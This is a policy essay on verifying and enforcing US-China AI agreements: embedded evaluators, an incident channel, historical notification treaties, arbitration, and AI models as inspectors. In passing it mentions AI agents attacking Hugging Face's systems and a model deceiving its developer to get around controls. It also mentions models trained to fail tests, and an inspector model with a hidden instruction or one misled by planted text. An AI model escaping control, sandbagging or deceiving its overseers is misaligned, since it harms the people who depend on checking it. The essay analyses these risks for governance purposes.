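Two weeks after the signing, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving METR staff access similar to an employee's. An outside assessor with such access is called an *embedded evaluator*. Six METR employees received company equipment, workspace and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reported that the company could not veto the evaluators' conclusions but could still require redactions.

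METR's published work on Anthropic shows how much the terms varied within a few months.

| Assessment | What METR could see | Anthropic's control over the text |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1, September | Scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire, one interview and ten working days with the model | Could review and edit it |
| Misalignment section of the risk report, October | The internal version of the report | Could veto or redact it, but made no redactions |
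| Research speed-up, November | Internal data and about fifteen interviews over eleven weeks | Could redact it, but METR could disclose this |

In September, METR (2026) described its Mythos 5.1 work as preliminary because most of the evidence had come from the company under assessment. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) also had limited access for their October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, and called it relatively lightweight. The right to disclose redactions, added in November, is valuable because it lets readers know that evidence is missing and that the conclusions depend on it, even though they cannot see it.

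Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators need expertise and should not hold shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. METR took no payment for the November assessment, only free use of Anthropic's models, mostly to analyse data. But METR works inside the company at Anthropic's invitation, and an evaluator that hopes to be invited back has a reason to soften its criticism. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, and Accenture, a consulting firm. A competitor might question Accenture's independence because it has a commercial partnership with Anthropic.

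A convincing verdict takes more than access. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests also matter, EconoTimes reported. Repeatability is the hardest of these to achieve for the November assessment, because another team would need the same confidential data to see whether it got the same answer.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Embedded evaluators depend on employees' willingness to share information with them. On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

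The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its interests before safety. Korbak said the company's complaint, as relayed to him, was about the way of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, 2026) reports both accounts.

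OpenAI has a legitimate interest in protecting its secrets, and an employee can breach a confidentiality policy while trying to help an evaluator. But when the employer alone decides afterwards which disclosures were improper, a cautious employee will say less. This also weakens verification between states, since whistleblowers and staff interviews are two of the few methods Baker and colleagues considered ready to use. An agreement could reduce the uncertainty by listing in advance the kinds of records staff may show an evaluator and the channel they must use. A company that dismissed someone for a disclosure on that list would then have broken a rule, even if it gave a loss of trust as the reason.

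## The US-China channel for AI incidents

In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents but did not define an incident, so they left open what they must tell each other. OpenAI and the researchers it dismissed disagree over a similar question, namely what staff may tell an outside evaluator.

### What the two governments announced

In Beijing in May, Trump and Xi discussed an official AI dialogue but did not formalise it. On 20 September Treasury Secretary Bessent met the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, in New York and proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. Bessent did not explain how this would work (Lim and Kok, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, 2026). China's commerce ministry said the two countries held their first AI dialogue as part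 of their trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026), so the AI talks could suffer if the trade truce collapses.

Xi's state visit to Washington then ended without a formal AI agreement, as *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) noted, but each government published a few sentences about AI. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both versions. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a channel for "SI incidents", while China's State Council announced an "AI Dialogue" and a channel for "AI incidents". The White House promised the next exchange "by November 2026" and the State Council "in November 2026", so a mid-November meeting would fit the Chinese wording but arguably miss the American deadline.

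The two channels should cover the same things, since "super intelligence" (SI) is only the Trump administration's name for AI. CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026) reports that China's foreign ministry "attaches importance" to the American term, which is not the same as adopting it. A government that wanted to stay silent could use researchers' stricter definition of the term and say that no SI incident has ever happened.

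On 10 November Bessent described the channel as a way to send rapid warnings about serious incidents, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). He also said the dialogue would cover how to assess advanced models before deployment and keep them under human oversight. A week later the talks were still due, and public statements had not explained who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

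It is unclear whether officials then held the promised exchange, but the presidents discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump said afterwards that they favoured at least minimum guardrails but had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). On the same day he said he opposed strong regulation of AI. The presidents expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

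### Whose national security?

Neither government's description of the channel included Bessent's phrase about national security. If that phrase becomes the trigger, each government will apply it to its own incidents, so the government that had the accident will decide whether to admit it.

An American official could honestly have treated the OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 as a crime against one company, while a Chinese official could just as honestly have seen it as a warning that a leading American developer had lost control of its models. Two months later, three American agencies accused six Chinese firms, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of *distillation* (training a model on the answers of a rival's model). Washington might well call that a threat to national security, but Beijing called the accusation groundless and would have been unlikely to report the firms' conduct.

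The agreement does not currently require either government to warn the other of an incident. Bessent said that either side should be *able* to send a warning, and the published statements only promise to create a channel. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Lim and Kok that such a mechanism does not need strategic trust, only acceptance that both countries are vulnerable. He wanted named contacts, agreed classes of incident and emergency procedures. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, doubted that the two governments would use the channel effectively, and noted that private companies had no part in it.

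### A launch and a leak

The United States and the Soviet Union chose a much plainer trigger in May 1988. Each agreed to notify the other at least 24 hours before launching any intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missile, giving the planned date, launch area and impact area. The notice stayed valid for four days, so a delay for bad weather did not require a new one.

Nobody has to decide whether a launch is important, because a routine test of an old missile requires notice just as the first flight of a new one does. Satellites also detect the heat of a missile's exhaust within moments, so the other side would know if a government skipped the notice. When Russia suspended New START in 2023, it said it would keep sending launch notices.

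China has no agreement with the United States to give notice of missile launches. It still gave Washington some advance notice before it fired an intercontinental missile into the Pacific in September 2024, and the Pentagon welcomed this.

The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident has a vaguer trigger. In April 1986 a reactor exploded at Chernobyl, and the Soviet government announced the accident only after a Swedish power station had detected the fallout two days later. Governments adopted the convention that September. A country must notify others "forthwith" of an accident that may send radioactive material across a border if the release "could be of radiological safety significance for another State". The convention sets no numerical threshold for significance, and the country that had the accident is the first to judge whether the release qualifies.

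In the autumn of 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected ruthenium-106, a radioactive substance that comes from used reactor fuel. French scientists traced it to somewhere between the Volga and the Urals and estimated that people within a few kilometres of the source might have needed protection. Russia's state nuclear company denied any accident at its plants. The levels elsewhere in Europe were harmless, so even a government that admitted the release could have argued that it did not have to notify its neighbours.

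The vague trigger still has the advantage of covering kinds of accident that nobody foresaw, whereas the launch agreement covers only missiles. The drafters of the 1986 convention could not list every way a nuclear plant might fail.

| Question | 1988 launch notice | 1986 accident convention | US-China AI channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is covered? | Long-range ballistic missile launches | Nuclear accidents that may affect another country | "AI incidents" or "SI incidents" |
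| What is measured? | Hours between notice and launch | Whether a release could matter for safety abroad | Not stated |
| How much error is tolerated? | None | No figure | Not stated |
| Who declares a breach? | Either government for itself | Any member for itself | Nobody named |
| What follows from it? | Consultations | Consultations, then arbitration or a court, though many countries opted out of these | Not stated |

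An incident channel needs a clear trigger, but it also needs someone to receive the message. In January 1995 Norway launched a research rocket after notifying Russia weeks earlier, but the notice never reached the Russian radar crews. They took the rocket for a possible missile attack, and an alert reached President Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase. After American aircraft mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts. The United States and the Soviet Union sent their launch notices through dedicated centres staffed around the clock, and the United States and Russia had exchanged more than 25,000 notifications of all kinds through the same centres under New START by 2023. An AI channel that carried routine messages every week would be more likely to work in an emergency than one used only in emergencies.

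### Four triggers that need no opinion

Most AI incidents are accidents or crimes, so nobody can announce them a day ahead. But many produce a dated document, and an agreement could set a notification deadline that runs from that date. Suppose each government had 24 hours to notify the other after any of these events.

| Trigger | What starts the clock | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen weights | A developer tells its government that someone has copied a model's weights (the numerical settings that make it work) without permission | Thefts that nobody notices, and distillation |
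| Escaped agent | A developer or a victim reports to the authorities that a developer's AI agent has broken into someone else's computers | Break-ins that nobody traces to an AI, and the operations of spy agencies |
| Public alert | A national agency publishes an emergency warning that names an AI model | Anything the government keeps secret |
| Ordered shutdown | An authority orders a developer in writing to switch a model off | Models that a company withdraws by itself, or after a quiet phone call from an official |

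The first trigger avoids the phrase "confirmed theft" because someone would have to decide when a suspicion became a confirmation. The date of a company's report is easier to establish. The second trigger would have covered the attack on Hugging Face as soon as either company reported it to the authorities, regardless of anyone's views on its implications for national security.

The public alert is the easiest to check and the least informative, because the other government can read it. It would mainly force officials to make contact while the news was fresh.

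The trigger for stolen weights has the most serious flaw. If a Chinese intelligence service had stolen an American model, a prompt notice would reveal that the Americans had discovered the theft. Washington would want an exception for ongoing investigations, and someone would have to judge when it applied. A fixed delay for this trigger, perhaps 30 days, would protect most investigations without an exception, but the warning would come too late to help contain the stolen model.

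A government could also defeat three of the triggers by making sure nobody wrote the documents they depend on. Officials might discourage companies from reporting, or give their orders by telephone. AI incidents produce nothing like a missile's exhaust that would let the other government detect the omission. But a dated report that later leaked would prove the breach, whereas under Bessent's wording a leaked memo would show only that officials had not considered the incident a threat.

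Lists like this one also go out of date, as the ABM Treaty's list of missile-defence components did. The two governments could add an open invitation to report anything else, and agree that neither could accuse the other of failing to use it. This would keep some of the flexibility of a vague trigger without creating a vague obligation. The 1986 convention has a similar clause, which lets countries voluntarily report accidents they are not required to report.

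### How domestic laws define an incident

California and the European Union already require AI companies to report incidents. California's SB 53, as passed in 2025, lists four kinds of "critical safety incident". The EU's AI Act calls for reports "without undue delay", and the voluntary code of practice specifies deadlines in days.

| Event | California's SB 53 | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|
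| Someone steals model weights | Reportable if it leads to death or injury | 5 days |
| A developer loses control of a model | Reportable if it causes death or injury | Depends on the harm |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls | Reportable if it shows "materially increased catastrophic risk" | No separate category |
| A death | Reportable if it results from one of the listed incidents | 10 days |
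| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | Reportable if it is part of a catastrophe | 2 days |
| General deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 15 days for other serious harm |

Under SB 53, if a thief took a complete copy of a leading model, the company would not have to report it until somebody was hurt. That rule is clear, but a foreign government would most want to know before then. SB 53 also applies only to models above its computation threshold. The European code covers the theft itself, though only as part of a "serious" cybersecurity breach.

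Unlike the four triggers, both sets of rules rely on judgment. A company has to decide whether its model caused the harm, and whether a deception shows "materially" more risk. This matters less at home, because a regulator can question the company and fine it. Fifteen days is also tolerable for a regulator that wants to learn from an accident, but it is far too long for a government trying to work out whether it is under attack.

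China's rules on cybersecurity incidents, in force since November 2025, set shorter deadlines and rely more on numbers. Operators must report larger incidents within hours, and officials grade them partly by figures such as the number of people whose personal data leaked. These rules were not written for AI, but they suggest that Beijing is comfortable with numerical triggers. The two governments could also pass on to each other whatever companies report under domestic law. Company lawyers would then judge what to report, with their own regulator in mind rather than a foreign rival.

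### A clear promise that nobody can check

On 16 November 2024, in Lima, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments published the commitment. It requires no technical knowledge to understand, and neither government has an obvious interest in breaking it, since no leader wants a machine to start a nuclear war.

Neither the United States nor China can check whether the other keeps humans in control of its nuclear weapons. Nuclear command systems are among the most secret things a state owns, and an inspector who learned enough to confirm human control might also learn how to disable the system. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built Perimeter, a system that would reportedly have looked for signs of a nuclear attack and, if it lost contact with the leadership, passed the authority to launch to a few officers in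 a bunker. The American public first read about it in 1993.

Perimeter also shows how ambiguous "human control" is. The officers were human, but machines would have determined when they received launch authority. Today a president might personally order a strike within minutes because an AI system had reported incoming missiles, and whether that president was in control would be a matter of opinion.

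Trump and Xi reached a broader understanding in Shenzhen, according to Bessent. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports him saying they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". This goes beyond nuclear weapons, but "major" is a legal standard that the 2024 sentence did not need. Neither version provides for inspections, and satellite images of missile silos would not reveal a software update that ended human control.

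## Which AI requirements need a judge, and who could decide

Rivals cannot check each other's promises to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons. By contrast, anyone can check that a company has published a safety plan, but the plan may not commit the company to anything. The table sorts twelve possible AI requirements.

| Requirement | Can negotiators word it as a fact? | Can a rival observe the fact? | How easily could a party game it? | What would someone still have to judge? |
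|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computation cap | Yes, operations per run | Only with access to the chips or their records | With difficulty at declared sites; more easily with hidden chips | What counts as one run |
| Chip registration | Yes, an owner and address for each chip | At declared sites | By smuggling or using front companies | Which chips count |
| Waiting period | Yes, days since a dated event | Public release, yes; internal use, only from logs | Easily, inside the company | What counts as a new model |
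| Published safety plan | Yes, posted or not | Yes | Very easily, with a vague plan | Whether the plan is adequate |
| Running a named test | Yes, done or not | If an outsider attends | Easily, by testing half-heartedly | Whether the testers tried hard enough |
| Scoring below a limit on it | Yes, a score | Only with access to the model | Easily, by training the model to fail | Whether the score reflects its real ability |
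| Security of model weights | Partly, as a list of measures | Rarely, since showing defences weakens them | By leaving a gap outside the list | Whether the defences would stop a capable spy |
| Incident notice | Yes, if a dated document triggers it | Rarely, unless someone leaks | Easily, by not writing the document | Whether unlisted events matter |
| Ban on a line of research | Partly, as a list of approved techniques | Code, yes; ideas, no | Easily, by relabelling the work | Where the research would lead |
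| Human control of nuclear use | Yes, in words | No | Easily | How much the human must really decide |
| Absence of a dangerous capability | No, only failure on particular tests | Test results only | Easily, with weak tests | Whether the testers missed something |
| Evidence of alignment | No | Behaviour in tests only | Perhaps by the model itself | Nearly everything |

*A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) argues that governments can constrain AI development in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. This is true of most requirements in the upper half of the table, but an auditor could confirm every fact there and still not know whether a model was dangerous.

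Negotiators can sometimes reduce the judgment that remains. Scher and colleagues concede that no clear line separates AI chips from other advanced chips. Their draft treaty therefore measures the computing power of any group of chips that could train or run AI, so nobody has to decide what a chip is for.

The safety plan is harder for a foreign rival to check. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes the approach behind California's SB 53, in which companies design and disclose their own safety practices and government bodies check their claims. A rival can read the plan but has no officials who can question the company. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) warns that developers' self-reports do not replace outside oversight.

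### Turning a goal into a claim

The Safe AI Forum, which brings Chinese and Western scientists together, published a paper on this problem in November 2026. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, examine how governments can turn their goals for AI into "concrete, checkable claims". Take the goal of keeping a model's weights safe from thieves. Negotiators could replace it with three claims:

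- The company keeps the weights only on machines it has listed.
- No employee can copy them without a second employee's approval.
- A named outside team spent 500 hours trying to steal them and failed.

Each claim is true or false, though a spy might still get in by a route that nobody listed.

Shih and colleagues discuss three approaches to verifying claims such as a company's assertion that the model it released in March is the one testers examined in February. The approaches are based on oversight, proof and infrastructure, which rely roughly on people, mathematics and equipment, respectively.

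| Approach | How it could check the claim | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | An inspector records the model's digital fingerprint in February and compares it in March | The inspector may be dishonest, or miss a swap after leaving |
| Proof | The company publishes the fingerprint, with a cryptographic proof that the model with that fingerprint gave the test answers | It covers only the work the company chose to prove, and proofs for large models need far more computation than running them |
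| Infrastructure | A device attached to the chips records which model they run | Both sides must trust the device, and it misses chips that do not have one |

Shih and colleagues say the approaches are complementary and the mechanisms vary in maturity. Dong argues for proof in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by a research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, and notes that modern cryptography can show outsiders that something happened without revealing a model's weights or data.

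How much equipment governments would need depends on the claim they want to check. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) found that, even under pessimistic assumptions, existing hardware could verify some agreements, while others would need major investment first. The easiest claim to check may be that a data centre is switched off. In the survey *Recent work on AI workload verification* (2026), David (in Somerville), a self-described non-expert, writes that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites. Better verification tools would let the owners turn them back on.

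Narrow claims also protect secrets. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed* describes a scheme in which the parties agree on a few claims that outsiders can check, and withhold weights, customer data and the test questions. However, a narrow claim may miss the danger. Baker and colleagues point out that inspectors can confirm that a model scored below a limit, but deciding whether that limit addresses what the parties worry about takes a separate analysis. Drafters can do this analysis before anyone makes an accusation, when an honest disagreement does much less damage. Someone will have to decide later whatever the drafters cannot settle.

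### An arbitrator who must pick one figure

Suppose two governments agree to divide the computation cap every year by the gain in training efficiency. One says training became three times as efficient last year, and the other says six. An ordinary arbitrator can choose any figure and may be tempted to split the difference, so each side gains by exaggerating. In *final-offer arbitration*, each side submits one figure and the arbitrator must choose one of the two, so an extreme figure will probably lose.

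Some simple mathematics shows how far this restrains the parties. Assume that neither side knows the arbitrator's own estimate, but both expect it to follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ. A side that makes its figure more extreme gains more if it wins but wins less often. If each side cares only about the average result, these effects balance when the two figures differ by

σ × √(2π), or about 2.5σ.

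If both sides expect an estimate of about 4.5 with a standard deviation of 0.5, they should submit about 3.9 and 5.1. The next year's cap would then be either 2.6 × 10^23 or 2.0 × 10^23 operations, so neither side would risk a worse result. The arbitrator would have discretion only over which of the two fairly moderate estimates is closer to the truth.

Baseball players and their clubs have used final-offer arbitration for salaries since 1974. The United States and Canada adopted it for some tax disputes in a 2007 amendment to their tax treaty. If their officials cannot agree on how to tax a company that operates in both countries, a panel of three picks one government's proposal. The panel gives no reasons and sets no precedent, which avoids one of Washington's complaints about the WTO's Appellate Body. But Canada is an ally, and these disputes are only about money. China signed a multilateral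 tax convention in 2017 but did not adopt the optional arbitration clause.

The main objection is that the method requires each government to submit a number, which they can do for an efficiency gain but cannot usefully do for how well aligned a model is. The arbitrator also needs evidence, and the developers with the best evidence of efficiency gains have the most reason to hide it.

### Reporting facts without naming a culprit

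The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) administers the 1993 treaty that bans chemical weapons. In 2014 its head set up a fact-finding mission to investigate reports of chlorine attacks in Syria's civil war. The mission's staff could report whether someone had used a chemical weapon, but not who had used it. Governments find this kind of mandate easier to accept because it doesn't let outsiders blame them or their allies.

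The facts may identify the culprit anyway. Witnesses to several of the attacks described helicopters, which only the Syrian government had. An accused government therefore has a reason to dispute the facts as well. In 2019 the mission reported that attackers had probably used chlorine in the town of Douma. Russia, Syria's ally, rejected the finding and maintained that the attack was staged.

An AI body with the same mandate could have reported which models broke into Hugging Face's systems and how, leaving governments to argue over whether OpenAI had lost control of them. Its staff would still have discretion over which facts to look for and how much evidence was enough. China accepts foreign technicians in some sensitive places. *Local detours on a narrow path*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors work alongside Chinese officials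 in China's civil nuclear sector.

Finding neutral staff would be harder. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes audits overseen by an international network of AI safety institutes, which are government bodies that study and test advanced models. When governments launched such a network in 2024, China was not a member.

Competing American companies have come closer to a shared tester. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reported that in September 2026 Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry body to test models before release. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed the body and wanted the United States to lead it, so it would do little to reassure Beijing. *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) adds that Anthropic and OpenAI nearly agreed earlier that year to stress-test each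 other's public models. A competitor has the skill to find faults and a motive to look hard for them, but also a motive to exaggerate them. Like embedded evaluators, a competitor would need permission from the company being tested.

### Outvoting a rival

Rivals once let outsiders assign blame for chemical attacks in Syria. In August 2015 the UN Security Council unanimously created a joint team from the UN and the OPCW to identify the attackers. The team blamed the Syrian government for three chlorine attacks and the Islamic State group for a mustard gas attack, and Russia still voted to renew its mandate in 2016. In the autumn of 2017 the team blamed Syria for a sarin attack that had killed more than 80 people. That autumn Russia also vetoed renewal of the mandate three times within four weeks, which ended the team's work.

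No member of the OPCW has a veto in votes of the full membership. In June 2018 its members voted 82 to 24, with Russia and China against, to have the organization's own staff identify those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. The 82 votes were enough because the rules required two-thirds of the votes cast rather than of all 193 members.

Russia objected that only the Security Council could assign blame, and that the majority had in effect rewritten the treaty, which can be formally amended only if no member votes against the change. Supporters replied that the treaty lets the members' conference take up any question within its scope. Russia's procedural point was reasonable, but Russia had used its own vetoes to stop the Security Council from assigning blame.

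From 2020 the new investigators reported reasonable grounds to believe that the Syrian air force had used sarin and chlorine. In 2021 the members voted 87 to 15 to suspend Syria's voting rights. Russia rejected the findings, and in 2023 it failed to win re-election to the organization's executive council. Majority voting led to a verdict and a penalty, but it did not persuade Russia, the rival whose opinion mattered most.

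Two governments can't settle a dispute between themselves by majority vote, so they would have to admit other countries as voters. Before signing, each government would check how many of them were allied with the other. The voters would also have complete discretion, since nothing would stop a country from voting with its ally regardless of what the inspectors found.

### A council where both must agree

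Scher and colleagues would give the decisions to an executive council that initially has two members, the United States and China. The council acts only by consensus, and either member can veto the technical staff's decisions. A government accused of a violation must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If that does not settle the matter, the accuser can take it to the council, where the accused may be the other member and could block a decision.

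The outcome then depends on what the draft prescribes when the two disagree.

| Matter in dispute | Result if the United States and China disagree |
|---|---|
| Permission for a training run between 10^22 and 10^24 operations | The run does not start |
| The staff's order to pause a run | Either government can veto the pause |
| A short-notice inspection of a suspected site | No inspection |
| Whether someone broke the agreement | No finding |
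| The staff's emergency change to a threshold | The change lapses after 30 days |
| Use of force against a suspected superintelligence project | A government with "credible evidence" may act, and the council reviews it afterwards |

The consensus rule makes new training hard to approve, but it also makes suspected cheating hard to investigate. A government hiding a data centre could refuse the inspection that would find it. Its rival could then rely only on its own intelligence, outside pressure such as sanctions or, as a last resort, force.

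Rivals have accepted consensus before, since every American-Soviet arms commission worked that way, but those commissions failed on the most serious charges. The draft could let inspections go ahead when the two governments disagree, without giving anyone else a vote. Under the chemical weapons treaty, on which Scher and colleagues modelled their inspections, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council votes to stop it within 12 hours. In a council of two, the equivalent rule would let an inspection proceed unless both governments opposed it. The draft already limits inspections to 20 a year in each country, which would reduce harassment. Iran's opponents reversed the effect of a veto in a similar way with snapback.

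Governments might still be reluctant to request inspections. None requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention in its first 25 years, partly because an accuser that found nothing would be embarrassed.

### Presuming a violation

Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, proposes a pact with shared warning signs and enforceable brakes. Such a pact could use *rebuttable presumptions*, in which, once one fact is established, the parties treat another as true unless the accused disproves it. Baker and colleagues give an example from nuclear inspections, where other governments may take a refusal to cooperate as a sign of a real violation.

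When China joined the WTO in 2001, it accepted a presumption against its producers in investigations of unfairly cheap imports. Other members could disregard Chinese producers' home prices unless the producers clearly showed that market conditions prevailed in their industry. The clause was due to expire after 15 years, but China, the United States and the European Union then disagreed about what had expired. China brought a complaint against the EU and later suspended it.

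China thus accepted a burden of proof to join a valuable agreement. But it could fairly object that officials in the importing country decided whether a Chinese producer had met that burden, when that country's own industry had brought the complaint. The presumption shifted discretion to the officials who judged the rebuttal, and any presumption in an agreement would likewise shift it to whoever has that role.

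Negotiators can reduce that discretion by listing the acceptable rebuttals in advance. Suppose an owner cannot account for 1,000 registered H100 chips for 12 days, long enough to perform about 10^24 operations. The agreement could presume that they ran a forbidden training run unless the owner produced one of the following:

- the chips themselves, broken, for inspectors to examine
- a registered buyer who confirmed having them throughout
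- sealed power records showing that they were switched off.

The penalty could also apply without a finding of guilt. The owner might have to keep 1,000 of its other chips switched off until it found the missing ones. This would also penalize an honest owner that lost its records in a fire, and an accuser might try to sabotage a rival's records to create gaps. But the two governments would argue about records and broken chips rather than each other's motives.

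### AI systems as inspectors

Some judgments require someone to read secret material. To enforce the MIRI draft's list of approved techniques, for instance, inspectors have to read a developer's code, and human inspectors would remember it. An AI model could in principle read it, report only "complied" or "did not comply", and then be erased:

1. Both governments examine the model and a sealed computer, and record a fingerprint of each program on it.
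2. They agree on the exact questions.
3. The developer loads its code and data.
4. The model answers yes or no, and the computer deletes everything else.

Amodo lists methods for proving that a machine has erased its memory among the supporting technologies that verification schemes may need.

Rivals have never relied on an AI inspector, but they have built simpler machines to inspect secret objects without revealing the secrets. From 1996 to 2002 the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency worked on instruments that would measure the plutonium in a sealed container and show only a green or red light, to hide the warhead's design. The instruments worked in demonstrations, but the governments never used them to verify an agreement. The warhead's owner had to be sure that the machine leaked nothing, and the inspector that nobody had rigged it.

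Using an AI model as the judge makes it harder to detect rigging and to protect secrets. Engineers can examine a simple detector completely, but nobody can yet read a large model's weights well enough to rule out a hidden instruction to clear its maker's projects. The developer being inspected could also plant text in its own code to mislead the model. Even yes-or-no answers can leak secrets, since 20 of them can distinguish among about a million possibilities. The governments would therefore have to limit the number of questions as well as agree on their wording.

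Using the model would still involve discretion. Its answer to whether a method would "dramatically reduce" the computation needed for training would be an opinion, and the governments could not see the reasoning behind it. They could, however, measure its error rate beforehand by testing it on sample projects that both had already classified. If it wrongly flagged one innocent project in 100 and inspected 500 innocent projects a year, it would produce about five false accusations a year.

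The governments might use one American and one Chinese model and act only if both reported a violation. If the models' mistakes were independent, false accusations would fall to about one in 20 years, but the pair would miss 19 percent of real violations if each model missed a tenth. Models trained on similar text may make similar mistakes, so false accusations could be more frequent. A government could also rig its own model to clear its own projects, giving it the same veto it would have on the council. To prevent that, the agreement could send human inspectors whenever the two models disagreed, but the inspectors would see the code that the machines were meant to keep secret.
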